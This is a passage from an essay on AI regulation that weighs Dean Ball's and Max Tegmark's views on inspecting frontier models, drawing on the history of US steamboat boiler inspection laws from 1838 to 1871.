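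### Excessive food rules and immature tests

When Tegmark asked whether AI should have fewer rules than sandwiches, Ball answered that America overregulates sandwiches. His criticism is fair for some food truck rules, such as those that protect restaurants from competition. If half of the rules for food trucks are unnecessary, the fact that AI has fewer rules doesn't show that it needs more.

But some of the rules for food trucks are easy to defend. If New York kept only those on clean water, temperature and hygiene, a food truck would still need an inspection before it could open. Anyone who thinks that inspection is reasonable needs another explanation for why a frontier model should need none.

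Ball argues that useful standards come from experience. He expects AI standards to develop gradually over a decade or more, through products, accidents and lawsuits, and thinks officials who write them too early will make them unrealistic and burdensome. AI regulators have no equivalent of the food inspector's thermometer, and an early test might pass a harmful model or block a safe one. Tegmark replied that superintelligence might arrive before the standards are ready.

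A law could start by requiring independent tests and add pass marks as the tests improve. This would produce the experience Ball wants without waiting for a disaster. In the meantime, though, officials and the public might trust the tests too much.

### Three steamboat laws

Congress faced a similar problem with steamboats, whose boilers kept exploding. In the 1830s it paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to run experiments. The society reported on the causes in 1836 and proposed a detailed law.

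The act Congress passed in 1838 left out most of the details. It required boat owners to have their boilers inspected every six months but didn't specify a test. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, and the owners paid them for each inspection. The act also required owners to employ skilled engineers but didn't define the skills or require a license.

The 1838 act combined weak inspection with strong liability after an accident. Courts had to treat an explosion as evidence of negligence, and a captain or engineer whose carelessness killed someone could go to prison. Even so, about 70 explosions killed some 625 people from 1841 to 1848, according to the historian John Burke.

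The Steamboat Act of 1852 replaced vague duties with measurable ones. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its permitted pressure. The limit for a standard high-pressure boiler was 110 pounds per square inch, so inspectors tested it at 165. Engineers and pilots needed licenses, which inspectors could revoke, and nine supervising inspectors oversaw the system.

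Deaths from explosions fell in the years that followed, although the act was not the only change on the rivers. Most of the knowledge behind the act had been available since 1836, so the delay was largely political. This weakens the argument that AI rules must wait until the science is complete. But engineers understood much more about boilers in 1852 than anyone understands about frontier models now.

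The 1852 act covered passenger steamers but not freight boats, and its inspectors couldn't watch a boat between visits. In April 1865, the boilers of the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them Union soldiers on their way home. The boat had passed an inspection about two weeks earlier, but it had since undergone a hurried boiler repair and was carrying more than five times its legal number of passengers.

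In 1871 Congress extended the rules to nearly all steam vessels, required licenses for captains and chief mates, and put a single official in charge of the inspectors. It also let their board write binding rules, so the standards could change without a new statute. This flexibility would be even more useful for AI, because models change much faster than boilers did.

Inspection still didn't prevent every disaster. Five months after the 1871 act, the boiler of the Staten Island ferry *Westfield* exploded and killed more than 80 people. An inspector had approved the boiler weeks earlier.

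Congress took 33 years to get from the first of these laws to the third, learning from many explosions along the way. It could learn this slowly only because the deaths from even the worst explosion were limited to the people on one boat.
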